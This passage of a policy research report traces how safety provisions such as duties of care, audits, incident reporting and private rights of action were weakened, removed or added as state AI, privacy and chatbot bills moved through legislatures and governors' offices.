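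A match also doesn't show whether a provision kept its force. One of the researchers' examples is a duty to give nursing mothers break time at work. The earlier Senate bill required employers to "make reasonable efforts to provide a place" other than a bathroom, while the enacted law required them to provide one. The algorithm treats the two passages as the same idea, even though Congress had strengthened that part of the duty. It could just as easily miss a cut in a maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which changes only a few characters. *Text as Policy* applies text matching to state bills too, but someone still has to read a clause to code whether it was diluted.

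### Why business often loses in Europe

In the European Union, business loses surprisingly often. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied 70 proposals that the European Commission made between 2008 and 2010. In 95 interviews, Commission officials identified 112 disputed issues and placed each group's position on a scale from 0 to 100. The officials also placed the final outcome and the result if no law had passed. The measure of success is

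*s* = |*x* − *r*| − |*x* − *o*|,

where *x* is what the group wanted, *r* is the result without a law and *o* is the outcome. On tire noise, for example, manufacturers wanted no new limits (0), which is also what they would have had without a law. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limits (100), and the outcome was 75. The manufacturers' score was 0 − 75 = −75, and the environmental groups' was 100 − 25 = 75.

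Across all the issues, 65 percent of citizen groups and 39 percent of business groups gained more than five points. Twelve percent of citizen groups and 44 percent of business groups lost more than five points.

Yet proposals in the same data also became weaker. On a scale where 100 is the most regulation, the Commission's median position was 70 and the median outcome was 50. More than a third of business groups wanted the result they would get without a law, which was nearly always 0. At those medians, such a group ends up 50 points worse off than with no law, but 20 points better off than under the Commission's position. The medians come from many different issues, so they give only a rough picture of dilution, but they illustrate how a company can fail to prevent regulation and still succeed in weakening many of its clauses.

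Business did better when there was less conflict among interest groups and when the European Parliament had less power. The table gives average success scores:

| Circumstances | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| High conflict | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Low conflict | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Parliament shares power with the Council | −2.6 | 30.8 |
| Parliament is only consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |

This is decent support for the theory of quiet politics, under which business does best when few people are watching. It also suggests that an obscure clause may fare worse than a famous one in the same bill, although the study compared issues rather than clauses.

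Studies disagree about whether the type of group matters at all. In *The contextual nature of lobbying*, Klüver (2011) analyzed the text of submissions to the Commission from 2,696 groups on 56 issues. She found that success depended on the relative size of the coalition and how much attention an issue got, and that a group's own characteristics had no systematic effect. Dür and colleagues see it as an advantage that their study accounts for what would happen without a law. That choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement.

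Their method also leaves out anything business kept off the agenda, as they acknowledge in *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*. Most Commission proposals eventually become law, whereas most bills in Congress die, so an American company can reasonably hope for no law at all and has less reason to settle for a weaker clause.

### Influence after a law passes

When a law leaves details to an agency, companies get another chance to change them. Federal agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite written comments, which they must consider before issuing the final version. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with changes in more than 30 rules between 1994 and 2001. Agencies appeared to move final rules toward what business commenters wanted, but not toward what other groups wanted.

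Agencies can also cite a comment without acting on it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, describe Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments, including ones they reject, to protect their rules in court. Counting how often an agency mentions a company would therefore overstate the company's influence.

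Tran and colleagues analyzed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They found little sign in the comments that industry was overwhelming regulators with technical material, though they had expected it might. In comments of equal length, civil society groups included 2.3 times as many citations as businesses did, and universities 2.4 times as many. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the legal argument to the groups that represent them.

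The study measured the evidence commenters supplied, but not its effect on agencies' decisions. Businesses may also rely on other channels. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and 13 named advocacy. The interviews predate the first state frontier law, and because they record opinions, they can't show how often capture happens. But if the experts were right about agenda-setting, much of the industry's influence comes before there is a bill to amend, so studies of amendments will miss it.

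### Models that predict passage

Other researchers have built models to predict which bills will become law. Accuracy is a poor way to judge them, because predicting that every bill in the 2009–10 Congress would fail would have been right 96.5 percent of the time. Suppose a model picked 600 of those bills as likely laws and 300 of them passed. It would have made 300 false alarms and missed 83 of the 383 laws, for 383 errors in all. Predicting that every bill would fail also produces 383 errors, one for each law, so the two forecasts are equally accurate. But the model is far more useful, because a bill it picked would have a 50 percent chance of passing, compared with 3.5 percent for bills overall.

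In *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, Nay (2017) trained models on past Congresses and tested them on the next one, starting with the Congress that began in 2001. For newly introduced bills, facts such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party predicted passage better than the bill's wording. For the latest version of each bill, the wording predicted passage better, and combining the two always worked best. Committees tend to rewrite the bills they plan to advance, so a heavily revised text may be a sign that a bill is already moving. The result therefore doesn't show that better drafting gets bills passed.

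Nearly all models of this kind predict whether a bill passes, not which clauses remain in it. The model by Dür and colleagues is a partial exception because it works issue by issue. It correctly classified 68 percent of cases as a gain, a loss or neither for the group concerned, compared with 44 percent for always guessing the most common result. But these were the same cases used to build the model, and classifying them is easier than forecasting new ones. Whether a group gains on an issue is also different from whether a clause survives.

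To predict directly which clauses survive, researchers would have to match each section of an introduced bill to the final text and record what happened to it. Wilkerson and colleagues did not track how bills changed after introduction, which they describe as a separate problem. There is also very little frontier AI legislation to train a model on. Three state laws have been enacted, so ten provisions per law would give only thirty cases. These cases would not be independent either, because legislators trade one clause for another and states copy provisions from earlier laws.

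## Drafting histories of the state frontier AI laws

Four state bills show most directly how individual safety provisions fare in the legislative process: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315. Each went through at least one major rewrite, and the later bills borrow heavily from the earlier ones.

### SB 1047 (California, 2024)

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the most demanding of the four. The March 2024 version, summarized in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that it would have a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to build a biological weapon that causes mass casualties. Developers that could do so certified this under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the bill's other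 duties. Other developers had to secure the model, write a safety protocol and build a way to shut the model down, and they could not begin training while an unreasonable risk remained. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued safety standards and accredited auditors.

By June, the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the duties for those models had grown. Amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) ended the exemption for models thought to be safe, so every covered model would have needed a protocol and a shutdown capability. Beginning in 2028, developers would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed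 the bill, but the Senate committee had listed a number of technology companies among the bill's supporters.

Wiener made his largest concessions in August. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He calls several of them clarifications, but some changed the bill's force considerably.

One amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Under the old wording, a developer needed good grounds for confidence that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk. Under the new wording, it had to take reasonable care, the usual standard in injury law. If experts could not tell whether a model was dangerous, a developer that had run every sensible test might fail the first standard but meet the second.

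Another amendment limited when the attorney general could seek civil penalties. Shutdown orders and damages had always required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and the August text extended that condition to fines on developers. A company that skipped its safety tests would no longer have faced a fine if no harm or imminent threat resulted. The amendments also deleted references to court-ordered shutdown or deletion of a model, though developers still had to build a shutdown capability.

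The Frontier Model Division was also cut. An existing agency took over its three main jobs, which were updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The board meant to oversee the division survived and grew from five members to nine.

Some of the August changes strengthened the bill. Guidance for auditors became binding rules, and auditors who knowingly misreported their findings could be fined. Developers also had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, which earlier versions required them to send to the regulator.

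Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. In the passage of his veto message quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wanted safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". He objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts to recommend a policy.

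Wiener had aimed the August concessions mainly at industry and open-source developers, but the governor could still block the bill. Deleting provisions could not have resolved his complaint about evidence, at least as he stated it. So the veto doesn't show that any one clause, including the duty of care, caused the bill to fail.

### SB 53 (California, 2025)

Wiener's next bill left out the duty of care, the ban on unsafe releases and the requirement to build a shutdown capability. It followed the expert group's June 2025 report and relied mainly on disclosure. Even so, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology associations opposed it unless amended.

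The Assembly committee strengthened the bill in July. Besides adding the disclosure about dangerous capabilities, its amendments required annual audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would not start until 2030, to give what the committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Developers also had to disclose whether they could shut a model down, a remnant of SB 1047's requirement that they be able to do so.

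Gluck's account of the enacted law includes neither of those last two duties. Several others kept their names but require less. Incident reporting is the clearest example. Under the July text, a developer had 15 days to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Under the enacted law, such access, including theft of the weights, counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

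The enacted law also requires less in the model report than the July text did. The July text would have required a developer releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk to explain its reasons for doing so. The enacted law requires summaries of the risk assessments and their results, but not that explanation. For models used only in-house, the July text would have required developers to publish their risk assessments, while the enacted law requires large developers to send a summary to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months.

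Whistleblower protection narrowed from employees in general to those responsible for assessing or managing safety risks. The revenue threshold for the heavier duties rose from the committee's $100 million to $500 million. The final law dropped a proposal to let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The Department of Technology can only recommend such changes to the legislature.

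Not all the changes went in the same direction. The threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, which brings more risks within the law. The safety framework must now cover new topics, such as internal governance and the use of national and international standards, but it no longer has to describe how far outsiders could reproduce the developer's assessments.

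These changes fit the theory of quiet politics fairly well. In both July and September, journalists could have accurately reported that SB 53 required incident reporting, and few readers would have learned that the requirement no longer covered most thefts of model weights.

### The RAISE Act (New York, 2025–26)

New York's bill began much closer to SB 1047. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required appropriate safeguards against such harm, an annual compliance audit and whistleblower protection. Together, the release bar and the safeguards clause resembled a duty of care, since a developer could breach them even with complete paperwork.

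The New York State Senate and Assembly made the first cuts. The text they passed in June dropped the audit requirement, the whistleblower section, and a duty on companies training their first large frontier model to publish a protocol before they started. Employees lost the right to seek an injunction against a developer that broke the whistleblower rules, and the passed text stated that the act created no private right of action. The release bar and the safeguards clause remained.

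The change in penalties is harder to classify. At first, the maximum was 5 percent of the total computing cost of the developer's frontier models for a first violation, and 15 percent for later ones. The passed text substituted fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. The two formulas give the same maximum when

0.05 × *C* = $10 million, so *C* = $200 million,

where *C* is the total computing cost. The figure for later violations is the same, since $30 million divided by 0.15 is also $200 million. The change therefore raised the maximum for a developer that had spent $150 million on computing and lowered it for one that had spent $1 billion, from $50 million to $10 million. The largest companies gained the most.

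Governor Hochul then made her signature conditional on further changes, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes these changes to pressure from the technology industry on one side and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules on the other. The replacement text, published by the New York State Senate, omits both the release bar and the safeguards clause. It also cut the maximum penalties again, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and dropped the attorney general's express power to seek injunctions under the act. For the developer that had spent $1 billion, the two cuts lowered the maximum penalty for a first violation from $50 million to $1 million.

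The passed text required the safety protocol to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if the developer carried them out, so a court could have found a protocol inadequate. The replacement uses California's ten topics and requires the company to describe in detail how it handles each one, but sets no standard for how well it must handle them.

The replacement kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports but used California's narrower definition of an incident. It also added California's 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers.

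Yet Hochul's version added provisions that neither California's law nor the passed bill had. It created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must register with this office, pay its costs and update their registration at least every two years. A future official could use the rulemaking power to restore some of the lost detail, but probably not the release bar, because the power covers implementation of the new article and additional reporting.

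New York's March 2025 bill included an audit requirement, but the version the legislature passed that June did not, so Hochul could not have negotiated it away. The version that later replaced it doesn't require large developers to hire an auditor either, though they must describe how they use third parties to assess risk and report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. Two sources contradict these official texts. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York passed an audit requirement and later removed it, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among the law's current obligations.

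In May 2026, the RAISE Act's sponsor, Senator Gounardes, introduced a bill to add annual third-party verification to the act (New York State Senate, 2026), which also suggests that the act does not already require audits. The new proposal is stricter than the original in some respects, since verifiers would check whether a developer's redactions were proper and would need state accreditation from 2029.

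When a provision was removed matters as much to a forecaster as whether it was removed. New York's bill lost its audit requirement while still in the legislature, and California's lost its between a committee's approval and the final text. Hochul instead refused the release bar, which New York's legislators had passed. A forecaster who mistakenly blamed her for cutting the audit would expect audits to be most at risk in a governor's office.

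### SB 315 (Illinois, 2026)

Illinois considered mandatory audits before it took up SB 315. An earlier House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, proposed annual compliance audits and public risk reports at least every 90 days. Another, HB 4705, combined audits of frontier developers with child-protection plans for chatbots.

SB 315 started as a technical change to a lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Senators replaced the whole text with an AI safety bill in May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first AI amendment on May 11, the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later.

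The audit requirement was the most disputed provision. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. They argued that mandatory audits were premature without certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois legislation requiring AI safety audits. Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately reply to requests for comment, according to an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. Their lack of an immediate reply is weak evidence of their positions, because companies can leave opposition to their trade associations.

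Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, told Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers had looked into whether anyone could do the audits and found small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could, so "we were comfortable keeping it in the bill". Later amendments responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state emergency agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that favored the audits. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor and how developers could protect proprietary information, moved the start from 2027 to 2028, and stated that the law creates no private right of action.

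The delay was modest. In mid-2025, the California committee thought auditors needed until 2030, but Illinois's first audits are due two years earlier. Developers in Illinois must publish the auditor's report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly is stronger than New York's abandoned audit clause in that it bans financial ties between auditor and developer, which the New York clause did not. It is weaker in that Illinois officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report, while New York's attorney general would have been entitled to the full report. The Illinois text also lets a developer protect its secrets by stopping auditors from copying documents or taking notes.

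Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, included a sentence that excluded a model's original developer from the definition of "frontier developer" when an unaffiliated person made a modified version. Read literally, that might have released a company from the law once an outsider had modified its model. Edly-Allen's final amendment, filed two days later, closed this possible loophole by deleting the sentence.

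The Illinois bill lets developers comply by following a designated federal law or guidance document, but only if that alternative requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the bill's own. This condition would not protect the audits if a federal law overrode the state's.

The support of two leading developers probably helped the audit requirement survive in Illinois, since legislators could point to companies that would have to pay for the audits and were willing to. The requirement was also fairly mild, because it covers compliance but not adequacy. The rest of the bill was familiar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template across the three states, and Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026) reports that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to use similar laws to create a "de facto" national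 standard. A company that wanted matching laws could accept one extra duty more easily than a different bill. With only one success, there is no way to tell how much each factor mattered.

Anthropic backed both SB 315 and HB 4705, which Capitol News Illinois describes as the more stringent bill. If Anthropic had supported SB 315 only as the less bad option, it would have had no obvious reason to endorse a stricter bill that was also pending. It may therefore have wanted some of these rules, whether because it cared about safety, expected them to burden its rivals more, or both.

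### The provisions side by side

The table codes how three of the bills changed from a fuller earlier version to the final one. For SB 1047 the earlier version is the March 2024 text, for SB 53 it is the July 2025 text with the committee's amendments, and for RAISE it is the text as introduced. SB 315 spent so little time as an AI bill that comparing it with California's SB 53, its main model, is more informative.

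| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE | SB 315, against SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care or bar on unsafe release | Diluted | Never included | Removed by governor's deal | Absent from both |
| Shutdown | Strengthened | Removed (disclosure only) | Never included | Absent from both |
| Safety framework | Strengthened | Diluted and strengthened | Diluted and strengthened | Same, from 2028 |
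| Model report | Never included | Diluted | Added | Same |
| Compliance audit | Added | Removed | Removed before passage | Added, from 2028 |
| Incident reporting | Intact | Diluted | Diluted and strengthened | Strengthened: 72 hours, not 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Diluted | Diluted | Removed before passage | Same |
| Civil penalties | Diluted | Diluted | Diluted | Strengthened: up to $3 million for repeat violations |
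| New regulator or rulemaking power | Diluted | Removed | Added | Absent from both |
| Private suits (other than by whistleblowers) | Never included | Never included | Expressly excluded | Expressly excluded |

SB 53 and RAISE became law, so their columns allow a rough survival rate. Earlier versions of SB 53 contained eight of the listed provisions, and earlier versions of RAISE contained six. Eight of these 14 survived at least in part, a loose rate of 57 percent. None survived unchanged or with only strengthening changes, so the strict rate is zero.

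Those rates depend on how finely one divides a bill and which draft one starts from. Each row is broad, and the more clauses a provision contains, the more likely it is that at least one was weakened. Splitting "incident reporting" into a deadline, a definition and a recipient would raise the strict rate, because New York kept its 72-hour deadline throughout. Starting from SB 53's first draft would remove the lost audit from the count.

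The theoretical predictions were reasonably accurate. Legislators replaced the duty of care with a duty to publish, incident reporting survived with a narrower definition, and safety frameworks survived everywhere. But New York dropped whistleblower protection altogether, although its low cost suggested it would survive. Two states also removed compliance audits, which the theory predicted they would only delay or dilute.

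### Weaker within bills, stronger between laws

The state frontier AI bills gained some safety provisions as they were amended, although SB 53 and RAISE were each enacted with much less force than the fullest version of the bill. Committees added audits to both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Hochul's deal gave New York a regulator that the legislature had not asked for. The package of amendments that removed SB 1047's proposed regulator also tightened the rules for auditors.

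New York's enacted law has a shorter reporting deadline than California's and higher penalties for repeat violations, but it lacks whistleblower protection. Illinois took its deadline and penalties from New York and its whistleblower protection from California, and added the audits that both states had dropped. A provision's removal from one state's bill is therefore weak evidence that the next state's law will leave it out.

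Neither later state restored the duty of care, however. The provision that returned was an audit requirement, which was bounded and checkable, and two of the companies subject to it supported it. This fits the idea that open-ended liability is less likely than audits to survive the legislative process. It also fits the simpler explanation that Illinois copied the available template and had time to argue about only one large addition.

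The upward movement is not automatic either. Connecticut took only whistleblower protection from these laws in 2026, despite having the same models to copy.

Four bills would be a small sample even if they were independent, and they are not. SB 53 exists because Newsom vetoed SB 1047. New York's first text resembles SB 1047 and its last copies much of SB 53, as does Illinois's. The Chamber of Progress opposed both California bills and the Illinois one. A standard formula for correlated observations gives a sense of how much this costs:

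effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of bills and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. If *ρ* were 0.5, an invented but plausible figure, four bills would carry as much information as 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 independent ones.

The four histories are least informative about private suits. No version let victims of an AI disaster sue the developer under the statute, so no legislature had the chance to remove that right. New York's first text let employees seek an injunction if a developer broke the bill's whistleblower rules, but legislators cut this along with the rest of the whistleblower section. Evidence on how a broader right to sue fares has to come from other areas of law, where sponsors have included one in their bills.

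## Duties of care and private suits in privacy, child safety and automated-decision laws

Legislators have imposed duties of care and allowed private suits in laws on privacy, children's online safety and automated decisions. These laws mostly concern harms that already happen to individuals, such as an unfair job rejection or a teenager's suicide, so they are an imperfect guide to bills about future catastrophes. But they add cases to the sample, including some in which victims' families can testify.

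### Colorado's repeal

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, which help decide things like who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats people based on race, sex or similar traits.

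According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis noted when he signed the Colorado AI Act that it created a "complex compliance regime". Weeks later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said they would revise it. The legislature could not agree on a revision in 2025 and only postponed the main duties from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

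On March 17, 2026, the Colorado governor's working group released a framework that would substantially narrow the state's AI Act, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes. The framework would replace bias audits and detailed mitigation plans with transparency notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The governor's office said both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported it.

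Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April to block the original law. It claimed, among other things, that the law was unconstitutionally vague and burdened interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. It argued that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

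Three days later, at the request of xAI and Weiser, a magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the law or any replacement passed that session. The bar lasts until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned motion for an injunction, and violations before then are exempt from penalties. Legislators passed the replacement, SB 26-189, by large majorities, and Polis signed it on May 14. Rodriguez sponsored both laws.

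xAI's lawsuit probably added urgency to a deal whose outline already existed, since the working group had proposed dropping the most demanding provisions weeks before xAI sued. Federal pressure is harder to rule out as a cause of the deal. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026) points to a December 2025 executive order that directed the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws. Polis also needed little persuading, since he had publicly backed a ten-year federal moratorium on such laws, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

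The table compares the two laws, using the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) for the second.

| Provision | 2024 law | 2026 law | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None | Removed |
| Impact assessment | Every year, by companies using the system | None | Removed |
| Risk-management program | Required of companies using the system | None | Removed |
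| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None | Removed |
| Notice before use | Notice with a description of the system | Notice, which can be a public posting | Diluted |
| Explanation of a bad outcome | Main reasons for the decision and data used | The system's role, with more detail on request | Diluted |
| Appeal | Human review if technically feasible | Human review if commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can override the system | Diluted and strengthened |
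| Record-keeping | Three years, including assessments | Three years, with no assessments to keep | Diluted |

Half of these eight provisions survived in part, compared with 57 percent of those in SB 53 and RAISE. No provision in either group survived intact.

The removal of reports to the attorney general is surprising, because incident reporting should cost companies little and be easy to keep in a bill. But these reports covered failures to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so they lost much of their purpose once legislators removed the duty to prevent it. A forecaster should therefore ask whether a provision would still make sense without the provisions around it. Frontier incident reporting is less exposed to this risk, since California and New York define an incident without referring to a duty of care.

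Neither Colorado law let people sue over a violation. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the new act voids contract terms that would let a developer or user of the tool shift its own liability to the other. But if the employer never sent her the required notice, only the attorney general can act. He must usually give the company 60 days to fix a violation, a requirement that expires in 2030. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time position.

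Rulemaking may weaken the law further. In October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the attorney general's office kept the January 1, 2027 start date but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wanted that promise written into the rules because a policy statement does not bind future enforcement. Consumers face the same problem, since the office could also abandon a strict policy without changing the law.

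Colorado's law was easier to weaken than Tsebelis's theory predicts, probably because the governor, attorney general and sponsor all wanted to revise it within weeks of its enactment. Its main duties had also never taken effect, so nobody had come to rely on them. The case is also less relevant to frontier bills because Colorado's law reached ordinary employers, lenders and landlords that used AI tools, whereas a frontier duty of care would apply to a handful of developers.

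### Privacy laws and the Illinois exception

By the end of 2024, nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws, which give people rights over the data that companies in many industries hold about them (twenty if Florida's narrower law is counted). None of the nineteen gives people a general right to sue over violations. California allows suits only when poor security leads to a breach of certain sensitive data. It originally set damages at $100 to $750 per person per incident, or the actual loss if that is higher. Even this limited right is a serious threat to companies, because at those rates a breach affecting a million Californians could cost $100 million to $750 million.

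Nineteen laws are weaker evidence than they seem, because many states copied Virginia's 2021 law. With the same invented correlation of 0.5 used for the frontier bills, they carry as much information as

19 / (1 + 18 × 0.5) = 1.9 independent laws.

Some bills with broader rights to sue failed, so they are not in the count. Washington State's legislature repeatedly failed to pass a privacy act, partly because its two chambers disagreed about private suits. Vermont's legislature passed a privacy bill in 2024 that allowed suits against data brokers and the largest data holders. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, citing the private right of action among his reasons, and the state senate upheld the veto.

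Federal privacy bills have also moved away from private suits. In 2022, a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a bill that would have allowed them after a two-year delay, but it never reached the floor. According to conference slides by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the SECURE Data Act now before Congress would not allow private suits, would override state laws, and matches the minimum that those laws have in common.

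The best-known exception is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one, plus lawyers' fees. Legislators passed the act when few companies used biometric technology, so few had reason to fight it. Texas in 2009 and Washington in 2017 passed biometric laws that only the attorney general can enforce.

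The Illinois Supreme Court then greatly strengthened the right to sue. It held in 2019 that plaintiffs need not prove any harm beyond the violation itself, and in 2023 that each scan is a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, the defendant in the 2023 case, estimated that its liability could exceed $17 billion.

In August 2024, the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. For a worker who clocked in and out by fingerprint on 250 days, the possible damages for negligence fell from

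2 × 250 × $1,000 = $500,000

to $1,000. The right to sue, the fee clause and the rule that plaintiffs need not prove further harm all survived, so the correct code is "diluted". Companies facing billions of dollars in liability had every reason to seek full repeal. That they got a limit on damages instead supports the view that private suits are much easier to keep out of a law than to take out of one. It also supports the earlier suggestion that sponsors should offer a cap.

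### Why some chatbot laws allow private suits

Provisions allowing private suits have done better in chatbot laws. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 enacted laws as of late August 2026. At least three of them, in California, Oregon and Washington, allow users to sue. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) calls this a departure from most of the year's chatbot bills, which rely mainly on attorneys general for enforcement.

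The California, Oregon and Washington laws all require companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human, direct suicidal users to crisis services, and give minors extra protections. In California and Oregon, an injured user can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Oregon's law gives the attorney general no role, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. Washington treats a violation as a breach of its Consumer Protection Act, which generally covers injury to business or property. The act therefore suits a claim for wasted subscription fees better than a claim over a child's death.

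Tennessee may have gone much further. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, reports that the state made it a felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and allowed private suits for $150,000. Gluck and Fryc do not list that law, SB 1493, among those enacted. It could be missing because their tracker omits laws that reach chatbots only indirectly, but its enactment is too uncertain to count. A separate Tennessee law on AI in health care does allow private suits, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

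Child victims seem to help a chatbot bill pass, but they don't determine who can enforce it. They are the most obvious reason for the contrast with privacy laws, since parents of teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots had testified and sued, while few people can name a victim of a missing privacy notice. These deaths were equally well known, though, in states that chose public enforcement. New York's 2025 law is also about suicidal users, and only the state's attorney general enforces it. Colorado passed its law amid concern about several young people's suicides, according to the Miami Herald's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*. An earlier text of that bill, published by the Colorado General Assembly, also made the attorney general the enforcer.

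Smaller defendants are a less convincing explanation. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the laws apply to whoever offers the chatbot to the public, regardless of who built the underlying model. That includes OpenAI when it offers ChatGPT. It can also include a university with an AI tutor, according to Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* (2026). The defendants are spread across many industries, which under Olson's logic should weaken their opposition even though some are very large. Nobody publicly testified against Oregon's bill, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026). Companies may still have lobbied in private, and the final law has exceptions for products such as video games and voice assistants.

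Bipartisan support also doesn't explain which laws allow private suits, although it probably helped the laws pass. Democrats introduced 53 percent of the chatbot bills tracked in Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), and Republicans introduced 46 percent. Of the 16 enacted laws, eight had Democratic lead sponsors, four had Republican ones, and the other four came from committees or a budget bill. Yet the three states with a clear right to sue all had Democratic governors and legislatures. Illinois's frontier law also had bipartisan support but excluded private suits.

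The size of the extra liability fits the evidence better. Parents could already bring wrongful-death claims against chatbot companies under ordinary injury law, so the new statutes added little liability in the most serious cases. For minor violations, Oregon's law requires a plaintiff to show a loss or other injury, which Illinois's biometric law does not. If a chatbot missed one disclosure to 100,000 Oregon users and 1 percent of them could show an injury, the minimum damages would be $1 million (1,000 × $1,000), compared with $100 million without the injury requirement.

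Governor Newsom's decisions in October 2025 also suggest that the underlying duty matters. He signed SB 243, California's chatbot law, but vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms (Steptoe, *State AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026). The same victims prompted both bills, but SB 243 gave companies specific things to do, whereas AB 1064 required them to rule out harmful behavior in advance. The legislature had also removed a requirement for third-party audits from SB 243. A private right of action attached to narrow duties was thus easier to enact than a broad prohibition or an audit requirement.

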